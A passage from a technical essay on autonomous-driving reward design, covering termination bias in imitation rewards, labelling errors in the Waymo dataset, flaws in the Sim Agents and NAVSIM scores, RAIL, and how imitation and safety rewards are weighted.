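Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect a single choice, but it can affect behavior over a whole drive because a longer drive includes the constant more times. Many training programs end a drive when the car crashes, so the policy has some control over the drive's length. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that common imitation rewards contain this kind of bias, often called termination bias.

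| Reward per step | Sign | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Never negative | Prolonging the drive |
| log D | Never positive | Ending the drive |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either, but mostly negative early in training | Ending the drive, at first |
| log π_ref(a \| s) with discrete actions | Never positive | Ending the drive |
| r_θ inferred from clips of equal length | Undetermined | Either |

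The last row follows from how researchers cut recordings into clips. If every clip has the same length, adding a constant to r_θ at every step changes every clip's total reward by the same amount, so the recordings contain no information about the constant. The constant matters when the reward is used in a simulator where drives can end early.

Suppose a log-probability reward averages −2 per step, which corresponds to actions with a probability of about 14%, and a drive has 40 steps left. Finishing the drive would give a total reward of −80, so a crash that ends the drive immediately would give a higher total unless its penalty exceeds 80 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is still about 66. The action that causes the crash would also get a low reward under the traffic model, but even an action with a probability of 1 in 22,000 loses only 10 points. CaRL deducts 1 point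 for a collision, and three of the rewards in the audit by Knox and colleagues deduct 10, so adding an unscaled imitation reward to penalties of that size could teach a policy to crash.

A reward that is always positive has the opposite effect. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another policy returns from the second state to the first and repeats the first move before going to the goal, like a car that circles the block before parking. The discriminator classifies the step back as non-expert, so that step earns zero reward, but the policy earns the reward for the first move twice. With natural logarithms and a discount factor of 0.99, the looping policy earns about 2.4 in total and the expert about 1.8.

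This bias can also make imitation look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot with a discriminator that had learned nothing and output 0.5 for every input. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than behaviour cloning did, because it learned to avoid falling in order to keep collecting a constant positive reward. A driving policy could similarly learn to avoid crashes that end the drive without learning anything about how people drive.

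Their remedy is to add an artificial state that the driver enters when an episode ends, and to have the discriminator learn a reward for that state too. In tests with a simulated robot arm and 600 human demonstrations, the always-positive reward failed completely without this correction, and the corrected method learned the task quickly.

Driving recordings usually stop because the clip runs out, not because the trip has ended. If the training program treats the end of a clip as the end of a drive, the discriminator learns that human drives end frequently. If the program marks only real endings, the human data doesn't include the state after a crash, so the discriminator learns to score that state as non-human.

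Another remedy for a log-probability reward is to subtract the log-probability that the policy itself gives to the action. If the policy imitates perfectly, the two terms cancel, so it loses no reward by continuing to drive. In their experiments with many cars, Bhattacharyya and colleagues instead rescaled the discriminator's rewards to average zero. This removes the bias on average, but a car can still gain by ending the drive in situations where its rewards are below average.

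### What the recordings leave out and get wrong

Correcting for the length of a drive still leaves gaps in the data. Ordinary recordings lack crashes and contain few of the emergency manoeuvres that prevent them. Ho and Ermon point out that exactly matching the occupancy of a finite dataset would forbid every combination of state and action missing from it. A hard swerve around a child may be one of these, so an imitation reward can penalise the right action in an emergency.

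More training on difficult scenes does not necessarily reduce collisions. In *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the scenes in which their traffic model collided and trained it further on the human driving in those scenes. The collision rate fell only from 12.4% to 12.3%. They attribute this to the shortage of safety-critical data and the limits of imitation.

Recordings also contain human mistakes and bad habits. All four rewards depend on how often people do something, so rare and common faults affect them differently. The log-probability reward gives a low reward to a mistake that one driver in a thousand makes. But if most drivers exceed the limit on a certain road, it rewards speeding there more than keeping to the limit, and more data only makes that estimate more certain.

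Each recorded scene also has only one outcome, even where several would have been fine. This is a bigger problem for benchmarks that compare a policy with the single recorded path than for training, because a large dataset will contain many of the different choices drivers made in similar scenes. Chang and colleagues describe a recorded car that turned into a parking lot. Their policy drove straight on and stayed on the road, but it got a low map-following score because the recorded car had turned.

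Finally, the recorded paths contain measurement errors. Datasets represent road users as boxes whose positions and sizes come from a perception system, and a small error can make two boxes overlap or push one over the edge of the road. *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* (Cornelisse) reports that in 5,000 randomly chosen training scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, on average 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% an off-road event.

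Cornelisse thinks the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, which fits the US crash rate given earlier. Some of the off-road events may be real, such as cars pulling onto a verge or into a driveway that the map leaves out. The count covered only the road users that the dataset marks for prediction, whose tracks tend to be cleaner, so the rates for all road users are probably higher.

### The Sim Agents realism score

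These errors affect one of the field's main measures of human-likeness, the realism score of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, introduced it as a benchmark for simulated road users. A model sees about one second of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. For each road user, the scoring program makes histograms of nine features, including speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road. It then looks up how probable the recorded values are under these histograms. For feature j, the score over T time steps is

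m_j = exp[(1/T) Σ_t log p_j(recorded value at step t)]

and the realism score is a weighted average of the nine m_j. Collisions and road departures originally had twice the weight of the other features. According to Cornelisse, they now make up a quarter of the score each.

Developers use this score to choose between traffic models, including models that later supply a log-probability reward, so its faults can affect training as well as evaluation.

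Cornelisse first tested the score on scenes without recorded collisions or off-road events. Thirty-two copies of the recorded driving scored 0.82, the highest possible score on those scenes, and a random policy scored 0.45. Adding a single collision to each of the 32 runs lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57. Adding a collision at every time step of one run hardly changed the score, because the program only checks whether a run contains a collision, not how many or when. If the recording contains one false collision, a policy that collides at every step can score higher than one that never collides.

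Cornelisse then compared two hypothetical policies on 5,000 randomly chosen scenes, without removing the faulty ones. The first reproduced the recorded driving exactly. The second followed the same paths but had every collision and off-road flag set to zero, to represent a driver who behaves like a human and never makes a mistake. This second policy scored 0.72, far below the exact copy, and would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard at the time.

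The ranking is only a rough guide, because the leaderboard uses different scenes and the highest possible score varies between sets of scenes. That variation probably also explains part of the gap between 0.72 and 0.82. With a quarter of the weight on each feature, error rates of 4.2% and 16.3% would account for a drop of only about 0.05. Still, both imaginary policies drove through the same scenes, so the lower score of the error-free one does come from removing the recorded failures. (Montali and colleagues reported a similar figure, 0.722, for something else: the score of an exact copy of the recordings under the original weights.)

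Wang and colleagues found the same fault in a scene where noise made a human-driven car appear to hit the edge of the road. Policies that stayed on the road scored much lower there than one that sometimes left it. After checking the validation scenes by hand, they estimate that about 6% have this problem. Some low scores have another cause. When they trained their model with two standard reinforcement learning methods, it collided less often, but its realism score fell from 0.724 to 0.694 with one method and 0.703 with the other. The simulated cars also varied less, repeatedly taking the same cautious paths, which a measure of realism should penalise.

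The organisers aimed to reward realistic driving rather than the safest driving. Montali and colleagues define realistic road users as those that match the actual distribution of driving. They note that this distribution includes distracted drivers and collisions, and that removing collisions cuts off its tail. Including such mistakes makes sense in a simulator that tests self-driving cars, because without them a car that relied on everyone else being careful would pass the test.

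That argument applies to real human errors but not to errors in the labels, because a simulator gains nothing from reproducing crashes that never happened. The self-driving car itself also should not copy the distracted drivers it has to cope with. Cornelisse acknowledges the organisers' purpose and recommends measuring safety separately from human-likeness.

According to Wang and colleagues, the organisers had recognised the problem and planned to revise the scoring. In mid-2026, *ECoSim* and *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* still described a score based on the likelihood of the recorded future under 32 simulated futures.

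### When the model of the driver is wrong

A reward inferred from perfectly labelled recordings can still be wrong, because the inference depends on a model of how people turn their wishes into actions. Suppose a quarter of the drivers who passed close to the van had meant to pass wide but misjudged the gap. The recorded shares are 70% close and 20% wide, but the intended shares are 52.5% and 37.5%. A maximum-entropy model that assumes accurate judgement counts the misjudged passes as deliberate, so it infers a preference for passing close of log(70/20) = 1.25. The drivers' real preference is log(52.5/37.5) = 0.34.

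Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how large such errors can get. They measure the error in the model of the human by the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) log[p(a) / q(a)]

Here p is how people really act and q is how the model expects them to act. In the van example, the divergence is about 0.08. Hong and colleagues measure the reward's error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

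They first prove a worst-case result: for any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any model of the human, there is a possible human who is as close to the model as one likes, but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards, so it can be arbitrarily large if the range of candidates is wide enough. This holds even when every recorded action is the one the human was most likely to take.

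The proof changes the human's probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset. A driver like this would have a special liking for a steering angle of 2.137 degrees but not for 2.136. Changing the probability of such a narrow range hardly affects the divergence, but the inference method uses only the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

Their second result assumes that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards by at least some amount c > 0 everywhere. Roughly, this means that if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Under this assumption, which must hold for both the real human and the model,

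E[‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖²] ≤ (2/c) E[D_KL(human ‖ model)]

The left side averages over possible datasets, and the right side averages over the states the human visits. The bound is linear, so halving the divergence halves the largest possible squared error. In small grid worlds and a Moon-landing game, including tests with real human players, small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the reward. Hong and colleagues did not test driving, and they also found a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption.

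Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify a single true reward, but the shaping argument shows that this is not generally true. They bound the error in the reward's parameters but not in the resulting behaviour, and they note that in some environments a small error in the reward can cause a large difference in performance.

For driving, the small size of c may be the biggest problem. Suppose a driver chooses at every step whether to crash, and crashing has a penalty of C. Under the maximum-entropy model, the probability of crashing at each step is about e^(−C), or 2 in a billion for C = 20 and 1 in 10 trillion for C = 30. The Waymo dataset contains 103,354 segments of 20 seconds at ten steps per second, about 21 million steps for the recording car. With either penalty, it would almost certainly contain no crash by that car, so it could not show which penalty was right. The curvature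 c is then at most about 2 in a billion, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. Recordings can show that drivers strongly prefer not to crash, but they provide very little information about how large the collision penalty should be.

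## What it means for the two rewards to conflict

Engineers combine the two rewards so that each can fill gaps in the other, but in some situations the two favour different driving. "Conflict" has several meanings here, and two rewards can conflict in one sense but not another.

### Opposite rankings, different best choices and broken rules

Two rewards conflict in the mildest sense when they rank some pair of drives in opposite order. This may not affect the trained policy, because both drives may be poor ones that it would avoid anyway. The conflict is more serious when no policy is best under both rewards. Whether human drivers ever do what the hand-written rule forbids is a separate question, because it depends on how people drive, including what they do only occasionally, and not on how the rewards rank drives.

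Small changes to the van example show that these three things do not always occur together. The safety reward again penalises only passing close, except in the last row, where it also gives 0.1 points for getting past the van. The imitation reward is the logarithm of the human share.

| Human shares: wait / close / wide | Pairs in opposite order | Best under R_safe | Best under R_im | Do people break the clearance rule? |
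|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 70% / 20% | Close and wait; close and wide | Wait or wide | Close | Yes |
| 10% / 20% / 70% | Close and wait | Wait or wide | Wide | Yes |
| 49% / 1% / 50% | None | Wait or wide | Wide | Yes, rarely |
| 60% / 0% / 40%, with progress bonus | Wait and wide | Wide | Wait | No |

In the second row, passing wide is best under both rewards, so a well-trained policy passes wide however the two are weighted. The rewards rank waiting and passing close in opposite orders, but this matters only if something, such as an oncoming bus, rules out passing wide. In the third row, one driver in a hundred breaks the rule, but both rewards still rank passing close last. GAIL would treat this row differently, because its objective is to match the share of drivers who choose each action, including the 1%. In the last row, no driver breaks the rule, but the two rewards still rank different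 actions first.

Opposite rankings are almost impossible to avoid once a policy can choose at random. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study pairs of rewards for which there are two policies, π and π′, with

J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′)

where J is a policy's expected return. They had in mind a proxy and the true objective, but the definition is symmetric and applies to any two rewards. They prove that, over the set of all randomised policies, two rewards avoid this kind of conflict only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them scores all policies the same.

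The third row of the table illustrates the theorem. Always waiting scores 0 on safety and −0.713 on imitation. Passing wide 99.9% of the time and close 0.1% of the time scores −0.0004 on safety and −0.697 on imitation. The mixed policy is better on imitation and worse on safety, even though the two rewards don't rank any two individual options in opposite order. This happens because a return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Unless the two sets of weights point in the same direction, some small change in those frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues also show that this conflict remains when only policies that already score well on one of the rewards are considered.

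*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition too restrictive and proposes one based on how well the proxy correlates with the true reward. The objection seems right for driving, because a yes-or-no test would find a conflict in practically every combination of a safety reward and an imitation reward. It is more useful to know how much safety a policy loses for a given gain in human-likeness, and in which situations.

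### Opposed gradients during training

Engineers who train on two signals often report another kind of conflict. At each training step, the algorithm computes a gradient for each signal, which is the direction to adjust the network's parameters to improve that signal fastest. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, so that a small step along one makes the other signal worse.

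The gradients of the two rewards can conflict even when a single policy is best on both. Suppose a network has two parameters, x and y, the safety error is (x − 2y)², and the imitation error is (2x − y)². Both errors are zero at x = y = 0. At x = y = 1, the safety error falls fastest in the direction (2, −4) and the imitation error falls fastest in the direction (−4, 2). The cosine between these directions is −0.8, so the gradients conflict strongly. But the sum of the two directions is (−2, −2), which leads straight to the point where both errors are zero.

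Yu and colleagues say that conflicting gradients are "not detrimental on their own", but they expect trouble when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the error surface curves sharply. In their illustration, each task's error forms a deep, curved valley, and the best solutions lie where the two valleys meet. A standard optimiser reached the bottom of one valley and stalled before it got to that point. Their remedy, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. They prove that, for two convex errors, PCGrad ends either at the minimum of their sum or at a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. It can therefore help training get past a temporary conflict, but it provides no way to choose which signal should take priority when the conflict persists.

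To avoid gradient conflicts, *CoIRL-AD* (2025) trains two driving policies, one by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. At intervals it compares their accumulated rewards and moves the weaker policy's parameters towards the stronger one's, or replaces them outright if the gap is large. Using reward for the comparison is also a choice to trust the reward over the demonstrations, because it settles any lasting disagreement in the reward's favour.

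Gradients become more informative once training on a weighted sum of the rewards has settled, because the two weighted gradients then cancel. If neither is zero, no small change to the policy can improve one reward without making the other worse. Engineers can also look for a lasting conflict by training many policies with different weights and plotting the best combinations of imitation and performance. *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (2026) does this for several training methods. A reward from a discriminator gave the closest imitation, but changing its weight did not reliably control the trade-off. Such a curve can therefore reflect the limits of the training method as well as a real conflict between the rewards.

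### RAIL: imitation with a forbidden set

The clearest mathematical treatment of human rule-breaking comes from RAIL, short for Reward Augmented Imitation Learning. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, start with a set U of forbidden combinations of state and action, such as colliding, leaving the road or braking too hard. They then train a policy π against a critic D, which learns to give human driving higher scores than the policy's driving:

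min over π, max over D: E_human[D(s, a)] − E_π[D(s, a)] + r E_π[1_U(s, a)]

The first two terms measure the gap between the critic's scores for the human and for the policy. In the last term, 1_U is 1 inside the forbidden set U and 0 outside it, so the policy receives a penalty r for each step in U.

Their convergence theorem covers a stricter problem, in which the policy must never enter U at all. It makes three assumptions: the policy and the critic can represent any function, the critic reaches its best possible value in every round, and each policy update improves the objective. Training then converges to the policy that minimises

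∫ [ρ_π(s, a) − ρ_human(s, a)]² ds da

among those that stay out of U, where ρ is again the occupancy. The constraint does not disturb convergence because any mixture of two occupancies that are zero on U is also zero on U. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the assumptions may not hold exactly in practice.

If the human drivers never enter U, the penalty is compatible with perfect imitation, and the policy's occupancy converges to the human one. If they do enter U, the policy cannot reproduce that part of their driving, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues call a truncation effect. Using one policy for all the cars also limits imitation, because if the recorded drivers have different styles, the policy learns an average of them even when nobody breaks a rule.

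The theorem also determines what replaces the forbidden behaviour. In the original van example, suppose U contains only passing close, which people do 70% of the time. They wait 10% of the time and pass wide 20%. Minimising the squared distance divides the forbidden 70 percentage points equally between the two permitted options, so the constrained policy waits 45% of the time and passes wide 55%. Truncation can therefore also change how the policy chooses among the permitted options. The Jensen–Shannon divergence in the original GAIL would have kept the human ratio of waiting to passing wide, giving 33% and 67%.

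The experiments use a finite penalty, which does not guarantee that the policy stays out of U. In the van example, if a penalty r is added to the squared distance, the share of close passes is 0.7 − r/3. A penalty of 0.3 lowers the share from 70% to 60%, and it reaches zero only when the penalty is at least 2.1. If people never passed close, a penalty of any size would leave the best policy unchanged.

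To test RAIL, Bhattacharyya and colleagues divided the 45 minutes of Los Angeles highway data into three equal parts, trained on the first and tested on the other two. The simulator replaced 100 recorded cars with copies of the policy and ran for 20 seconds at ten steps per second. The penalty was R for a collision or for going at least 10 cm off the road, and R/2 for braking harder than 3 m/s². If several penalties applied at once, only the largest counted. They chose R = 2,000 after searching values from 0 to 5,000. They also tested a smooth version with R = 1,000, in which the braking penalty began at 2 m/s² and the off-road penalty began half a metre from the road edge, and both grew from there. For each setting they trained three policies and kept the one that did best in 10,000 simulated runs.

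Both versions collided, left the road and braked hard less often than PS-GAIL, the same imitation method without penalties. They also stayed closer to the recorded cars in position, speed and place in the lane throughout the 20 seconds. Adding penalties should reduce the events they penalise. The rate of lane changes and the time gaps between cars also became more human, which is more informative because no penalty refers to either. This is probably because human drivers rarely enter U, so the penalties mostly discouraged mistakes that the imitation method had failed to remove. The evidence comes from one stretch of highway.

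Hard braking fits this explanation less well. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that demonstrations normally satisfy constraints such as staying on the road, but drivers on this highway did sometimes brake hard. Taken literally, the constraint in the theorem would forbid braking harder than 3 m/s² even to prevent a crash. The finite penalty permits such braking but penalizes it heavily. Two seconds of hard braking cover 20 time steps and incur a total penalty of 10R, whereas a single step in contact with another car incurs R. If a simulator ended the drive at first contact, then counting only these penalties, crashing would score better than braking hard for two seconds to avoid the crash.

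### Which signal is right

When the two rewards conflict, engineers have to work out which is closer to the intended objective, and the answer varies from case to case.

| Situation | Hand-written reward | Imitation reward | Closer to R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parked van blocks the lane and drivers briefly cross the centre line | Penalises crossing | Favours crossing | Imitation, if the other lane is clear |
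| Most drivers speed or follow too closely | Penalises it | Favours it | Usually the hand-written reward |
| A labelling error makes a recorded car appear to hit another | Penalises the recorded path | Favours the recorded path | Imitation |
| Two cars reach a junction and one has right of way | Has no term for it | Favours yielding | Imitation |
| A hazard that neither the rules nor the recordings cover | No penalty | No relevant examples | Neither |

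A labelling error that makes a collision appear in the driving log is a special case, because the real driver did nothing wrong. The model should copy the driver's path but not the apparent collision, though a score such as the Sim Agents realism score can reward copying the collision too.

A reward that includes progress but has no term for yielding favors taking another car's turn, because the car then arrives sooner, so it does not leave right of way to imitation. Skalse and colleagues illustrate when a reward can safely leave things out with a robot that has three equally important rooms to clean. A reward that covers two of the rooms never misranks two cleaning plans, but a reward that covers only one does, because it scores cleaning that room above cleaning the other two. Roughly, everything the reward omits must together matter less than any single thing it includes. A driving reward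 that includes a few seconds of progress and omits right of way fails this test.

Imitation rewards can also be misleading even when the human drove well. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *DriveDPO* that a path can lie very close to the human one and still leave the lane and hit something while overtaking. A reward based on distance from the human path would penalise it only slightly. When the car ahead brakes, the same reward penalises stopping two metres too late and two metres too early equally.

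In the last row of the table, the two rewards do not conflict. Suppose a badly tied mattress is about to slide off the trailer ahead. The gap to the trailer is large enough to avoid a penalty from the safety reward, and the recorded drivers in similar traffic kept their speed, so both rewards favour keeping speed. A system that looks for disagreement between its rewards would not flag this case.

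When the rewards rank two actions in opposite order, exactly one reward agrees with R*, unless R* scores the two actions equally. The scores alone are not enough to tell which. In the van example, the scores are the same whether the van is empty or someone is about to step out. Any method that receives only these scores has to treat both cases alike, so if the right action differs between them, it will be wrong in one.

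The circumstances in which drivers break a rule are a better guide to whether they have a good reason than the number who break it. Most drivers may cross the centre line to pass a van, and most may also speed. But drivers cross the line when something blocks their lane and then return, whereas many speed on an open road with no such reason. To use that difference, an engineer needs a description of the situation as well as the two scores.

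### How NAVSIM scores human driving

Benchmarks face the same problem when they apply hand-written rules to recorded human driving. In *NAVSIM* (2024), a widely used benchmark, a policy receives real sensor data and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that path in log replay. The result is the PDM score:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

NC is 1 if the car has no at-fault collision, 0.5 if it has one with a static object and 0 if it has one with a road user. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. EP measures progress, TTC checks that the car is never about to hit something, and C measures comfort. The score runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually multiply it by 100.

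Recorded human driving scores 94.8 out of 100 on NAVSIM. It gets 100 for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress, so it loses nearly all of the 5.2 points on progress. NAVSIM measures progress against PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that has exact information about its surroundings and searches for a path that gets far without a collision. A policy that copied the human perfectly would lose the same 5.2 points, so the best policy under this score is not the human one. Some drivers may have slowed down for things the score doesn't measure, such as stop signs. PDM-Closed scores 89.1 in the comparison by Shang and colleagues, mainly because it has more collisions and near-collisions than the human drivers.

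The three human subscores are perfect because of how the organisers selected the scenes. To remove labelling errors and ensure an acceptable solution existed, they discarded every scene in which the human scored below 0.8. A collision with a static object limits the score to 0.5, a failed time-to-collision check limits it to 0.58, and leaving the drivable area or hitting a road user makes it zero. The filter therefore removed every scene with any of these failures. Human driving scored 91 before the filtering, which also removed easy scenes.

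Discarding these scenes removes false collisions, but also cases in which a driver had a good reason to break a rule, such as pulling onto the verge to get round an obstacle. The organisers filtered the 103,000 training scenes in the same way, so a policy trained only on them has no human examples of justified rule-breaking. *ReCogDrive* (2025) also uses the score directly in training, as the reward alongside a behaviour-cloning term.

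### The waiver in NAVSIM v2

NAVSIM v2 forgives the violation instead. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, add terms for driving direction, traffic lights and lane keeping, and replace the comfort term with two stricter ones. They also ignore a penalty if the human driver committed the same violation in the same scene. They give two reasons: labels can be wrong, and some violations are sensible, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get round a static obstacle. *PlanWAM* (2026) writes out the rule for each subscore m:

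filter_m = 1 if m(human) = 0, and m(agent) otherwise

If the recorded driver crossed the centre line to pass the van and scored zero for driving direction, every policy gets full marks for direction in that scene. Crossing then scores the same as waiting on direction and higher on progress, which is probably right when the van is parked and the oncoming lane is clear.

If the recorded driver ran a red light, the traffic-light term likewise becomes 1 for every policy, and a policy that runs the light can score higher than one that stops because it makes more progress. The waiver depends only on whether the human broke the rule, so it cannot distinguish a justified violation from a bad habit. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the waiver could overlook important failures, because human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety".

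The waiver can also excuse much more than the human did, because it switches off a whole subscore for the scene. If the driver entered the opposite lane for one second, a policy that stays there for all four seconds still gets full marks for direction. A labelling error that makes the human appear to hit a pedestrian sets the collision term to 1, even for a policy that hits a different pedestrian. The time-to-collision check might have caught the policy's collision, but the same labelling error probably makes the human fail that check too, which waives it.

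The formula can penalize a policy for copying a driver's small violation but not a larger one. It waives the penalty only when the human scores 0, and driving direction can score 0, 0.5 or 1, as *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) lists. If the recorded driver strayed a little into the opposite lane and scored 0.5, a policy that does the same has its total halved. If the driver strayed further and scored 0, a policy that does the same loses nothing. The rule Cao and colleagues give in words seems to cover both cases.

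Each scene also has only one recorded driver. If 30% of drivers would cross the line to pass a particular van, the waiver excuses crossing in about 30% of such scenes, and a policy that crosses is penalised in the rest. The manoeuvre is just as safe either way, so part of a policy's score depends on which driver was recorded.

The details of the waiver have affected published results. *DriveFuture* (2026) uses separate names for scores calculated before and after a fix to the human filter, and *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) uses a corrected program that recalculates the total after applying the waiver. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

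The waiver applies only when a human breaks a rule, so it doesn't affect differences in driving style. In the March 2026 leaderboard of Cao and colleagues, ZTRS, a planner trained without imitation, stayed in the drivable area in 97.5% of the original scenes, compared with 79.5% for LTF, an older planner trained on human driving. But LTF scored higher for progress (84.1 to 66.6) and for the comfort measure that compares successive plans (79.1 to 44.0). The planners also use different networks, so imitation may not account for the whole difference. ZTRS had the higher total, 48.1 to 25.1, under a formula that reduces a scene's score to zero if the car leaves the drivable area but lowers it only slightly for an uncomfortable plan.

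## Adding the two signals with a fixed weight

The most common way to use both signals is to add them, with the imitation weight λ setting how much human driving counts. Some researchers add the two rewards, while others add two training losses, which are quantities that training tries to minimize. Both methods are called combining imitation with reinforcement learning, but they can produce quite different policies.

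### Adding rewards and adding losses

When engineers add the rewards, every time step of a drive gets one combined score, and training maximises the expected total:

E_π[Σ γ^t (R_safe(s_t, a_t) + λ R_im(s_t, a_t))]

When they add the losses, they leave the hand-written reward alone and place the behaviour-cloning objective next to it (written here as something to maximise):

E_π[Σ γ^t R_safe(s_t, a_t)] + λ E_demos[log π(a | s)]

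E_π averages over the situations that the policy reaches by its own driving, while E_demos averages only over the recorded situations. So if the car drifts to a position that nobody recorded, R_safe is the only direct signal. The network may still generalise from similar recorded situations, but training does not check whether it does so correctly. When the two rewards are added, R_im scores the drift itself. It also favours actions that bring the car back to human-like driving, because they lead to higher imitation rewards later in the drive.

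The drawback of adding rewards is that R_im needs a sensible value everywhere the policy might go. One simple choice is the car's distance from where the human driver was at the same moment. *DriveMLP* (2026) uses a reward of this kind, based on position and speed, and describes it as a closed-loop counterpart of behaviour cloning. The distance means little far from the recorded path, because the replayed traffic no longer fits what the car is doing. *DriveMLP* therefore ends the drive when the car strays too far.

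Lu and colleagues add losses, and they see it as an advantage that the imitation loss gives no signal in unrecorded situations. They think the demonstrations should guide the policy where they are plentiful, and the safety reward should take over where they are scarce. *ReCogDrive* uses a cloning term to keep the policy from collapsing while it explores.

### The weight as an exchange rate

In the van example, with the logarithm of the human share as R_im, adding the rewards gives these scores:

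| Option | R_safe | R_im | R_safe + λ R_im |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −2.30 | −2.30λ |
| Pass close | −0.4 | −0.36 | −0.4 − 0.36λ |
| Pass wide | 0 | −1.61 | −1.61λ |

Passing wide scores higher than passing close when 1.25λ is less than 0.4, or λ is below about 0.32. Above that value, passing close scores higher. Waiting is never the sole best choice, because passing wide scores higher than waiting at any positive λ and the same at λ = 0. Any positive λ therefore stops a well-trained policy from waiting behind the van for ever, which R_safe alone would allow.

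The weight λ converts between the units of the two rewards. R_safe is measured in metres of missing clearance and R_im in logarithms of human frequency. At λ = 0.32, being 3.5 times as common among human drivers makes up for 40 cm of missing clearance. If the engineers double the clearance penalty, the threshold doubles to 0.64. If they compute R_im with base-2 logarithms, every imitation score grows by a factor of 1.44 and the threshold falls to 0.22. A value of λ therefore carries over from one paper to another only if both papers use the same scale for each reward. The time step also affects the balance between the rewards. If the simulator takes twice as many steps per second, an imitation penalty for distance that is charged at every step doubles over a drive, but a one-off crash penalty stays the same.

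A fixed λ also can't be right both for an empty van, which needs a value above 0.32, and for a van that someone is about to get out of, which needs a value below 0.32, unless R_safe or the human shares differ between the two cases. The shares might differ if drivers can see the person through the window.

Adding losses has no such threshold. For a single choice, the best policy gives each option the probability λh / (c − R_safe), where h is the option's human share and c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. At λ = 0.32, c is 0.16.

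| λ | Best choice with added rewards | Best policy with added losses: wait / close / wide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Pass wide | 28% / 16% / 56% |
| 0.32 | Close and wide about equal | 20% / 40% / 40% |
| 1 | Pass close | 13% / 60% / 26% |

With added rewards, a small change in λ near the threshold switches the policy from never passing close to always passing close. With added losses, the share of close passes rises gradually towards the human drivers' 70%, and the policy always waits half as often as it passes wide, as the human drivers do. Adding the losses cannot rule out close passes at any positive λ.

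In practice, engineers find λ by trial and error. In the racing experiments of *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control*, raising the imitation coefficient from 0.5 to 1.6 improved imitation by about a third but made the driving less competitive. The experiments also tested an alternative that adjusts the coefficient automatically during training.

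### An early mixture of rules and data

Emuna, Borowsky and Biess (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human-Like Driving Policies in Collision Avoidance Tasks*, added a rule-based and a data-driven reward for a simulated car on a two-lane road. Four people drove eight laps of the 4.7 km track, which had 17 barricades to steer round. Two of them had trouble staying in lane, and the researchers kept the data of a single, steadier driver. From those laps they built a statistical model of the driver's speed V_h and sideways position D_h at each point along the road. The reward per step was

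V_h − |V_h − V| − 20 |D_h − D| − 100 |change in steering| − 10 |change in pedal|

where V and D are the car's own speed and position. The speed and position terms imitate the driver, and the last two are rules for smooth driving. Hitting a barricade, leaving the road, driving the wrong way or dropping below 5 km/h ended the drive with a reward of −100.

The weights again determine how much each term counts relative to the others. If speed is in km/h, a position error of one metre lowers the reward as much as a speed error of 20 km/h. A car that matches a human speed of 80 km/h earns about 80 points per step, so with the discount factor of 0.98 the rest of the drive is worth roughly 4,000 points. Losing those points deters a crash far more than the crash penalty of −100 does. This is the bias towards prolonging the drive that Kostrikov and colleagues described, and here it happens to favour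 safety.

The trained policy matched the driver's position on the road well but drove too fast, and training for up to five days did not fix this. Emuna and colleagues blame the car's 300 m view, because the human driver could glance towards a barricade behind a bend that this view could not show. They also trained with a different sampled human path as the target in each episode, to reproduce the driver's variability as well as the average. When a robotics conference audience watched videos of the human and the policy, only about 40% correctly picked out the human. On new roads, the policy hit obstacles placed in sharp bends, a combination missing from its training. The experiment provides little evidence about conflict between the two rewards, since a careful driver on an otherwise empty road was already following the rules.

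### Waymo's BC-SAC

The system that Lu and colleagues at Waymo built in 2022 was the first large test of the combination on real driving data, by their account. They named it BC-SAC, because it adds behaviour cloning to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. SAC trains two networks. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the return that follows from taking action a in situation s, and the actor is the policy itself. BC-SAC trains the actor to maximise

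E_π[Q(s, a) + H(π(· | s))] + λ E_demos[log π(a | s)]

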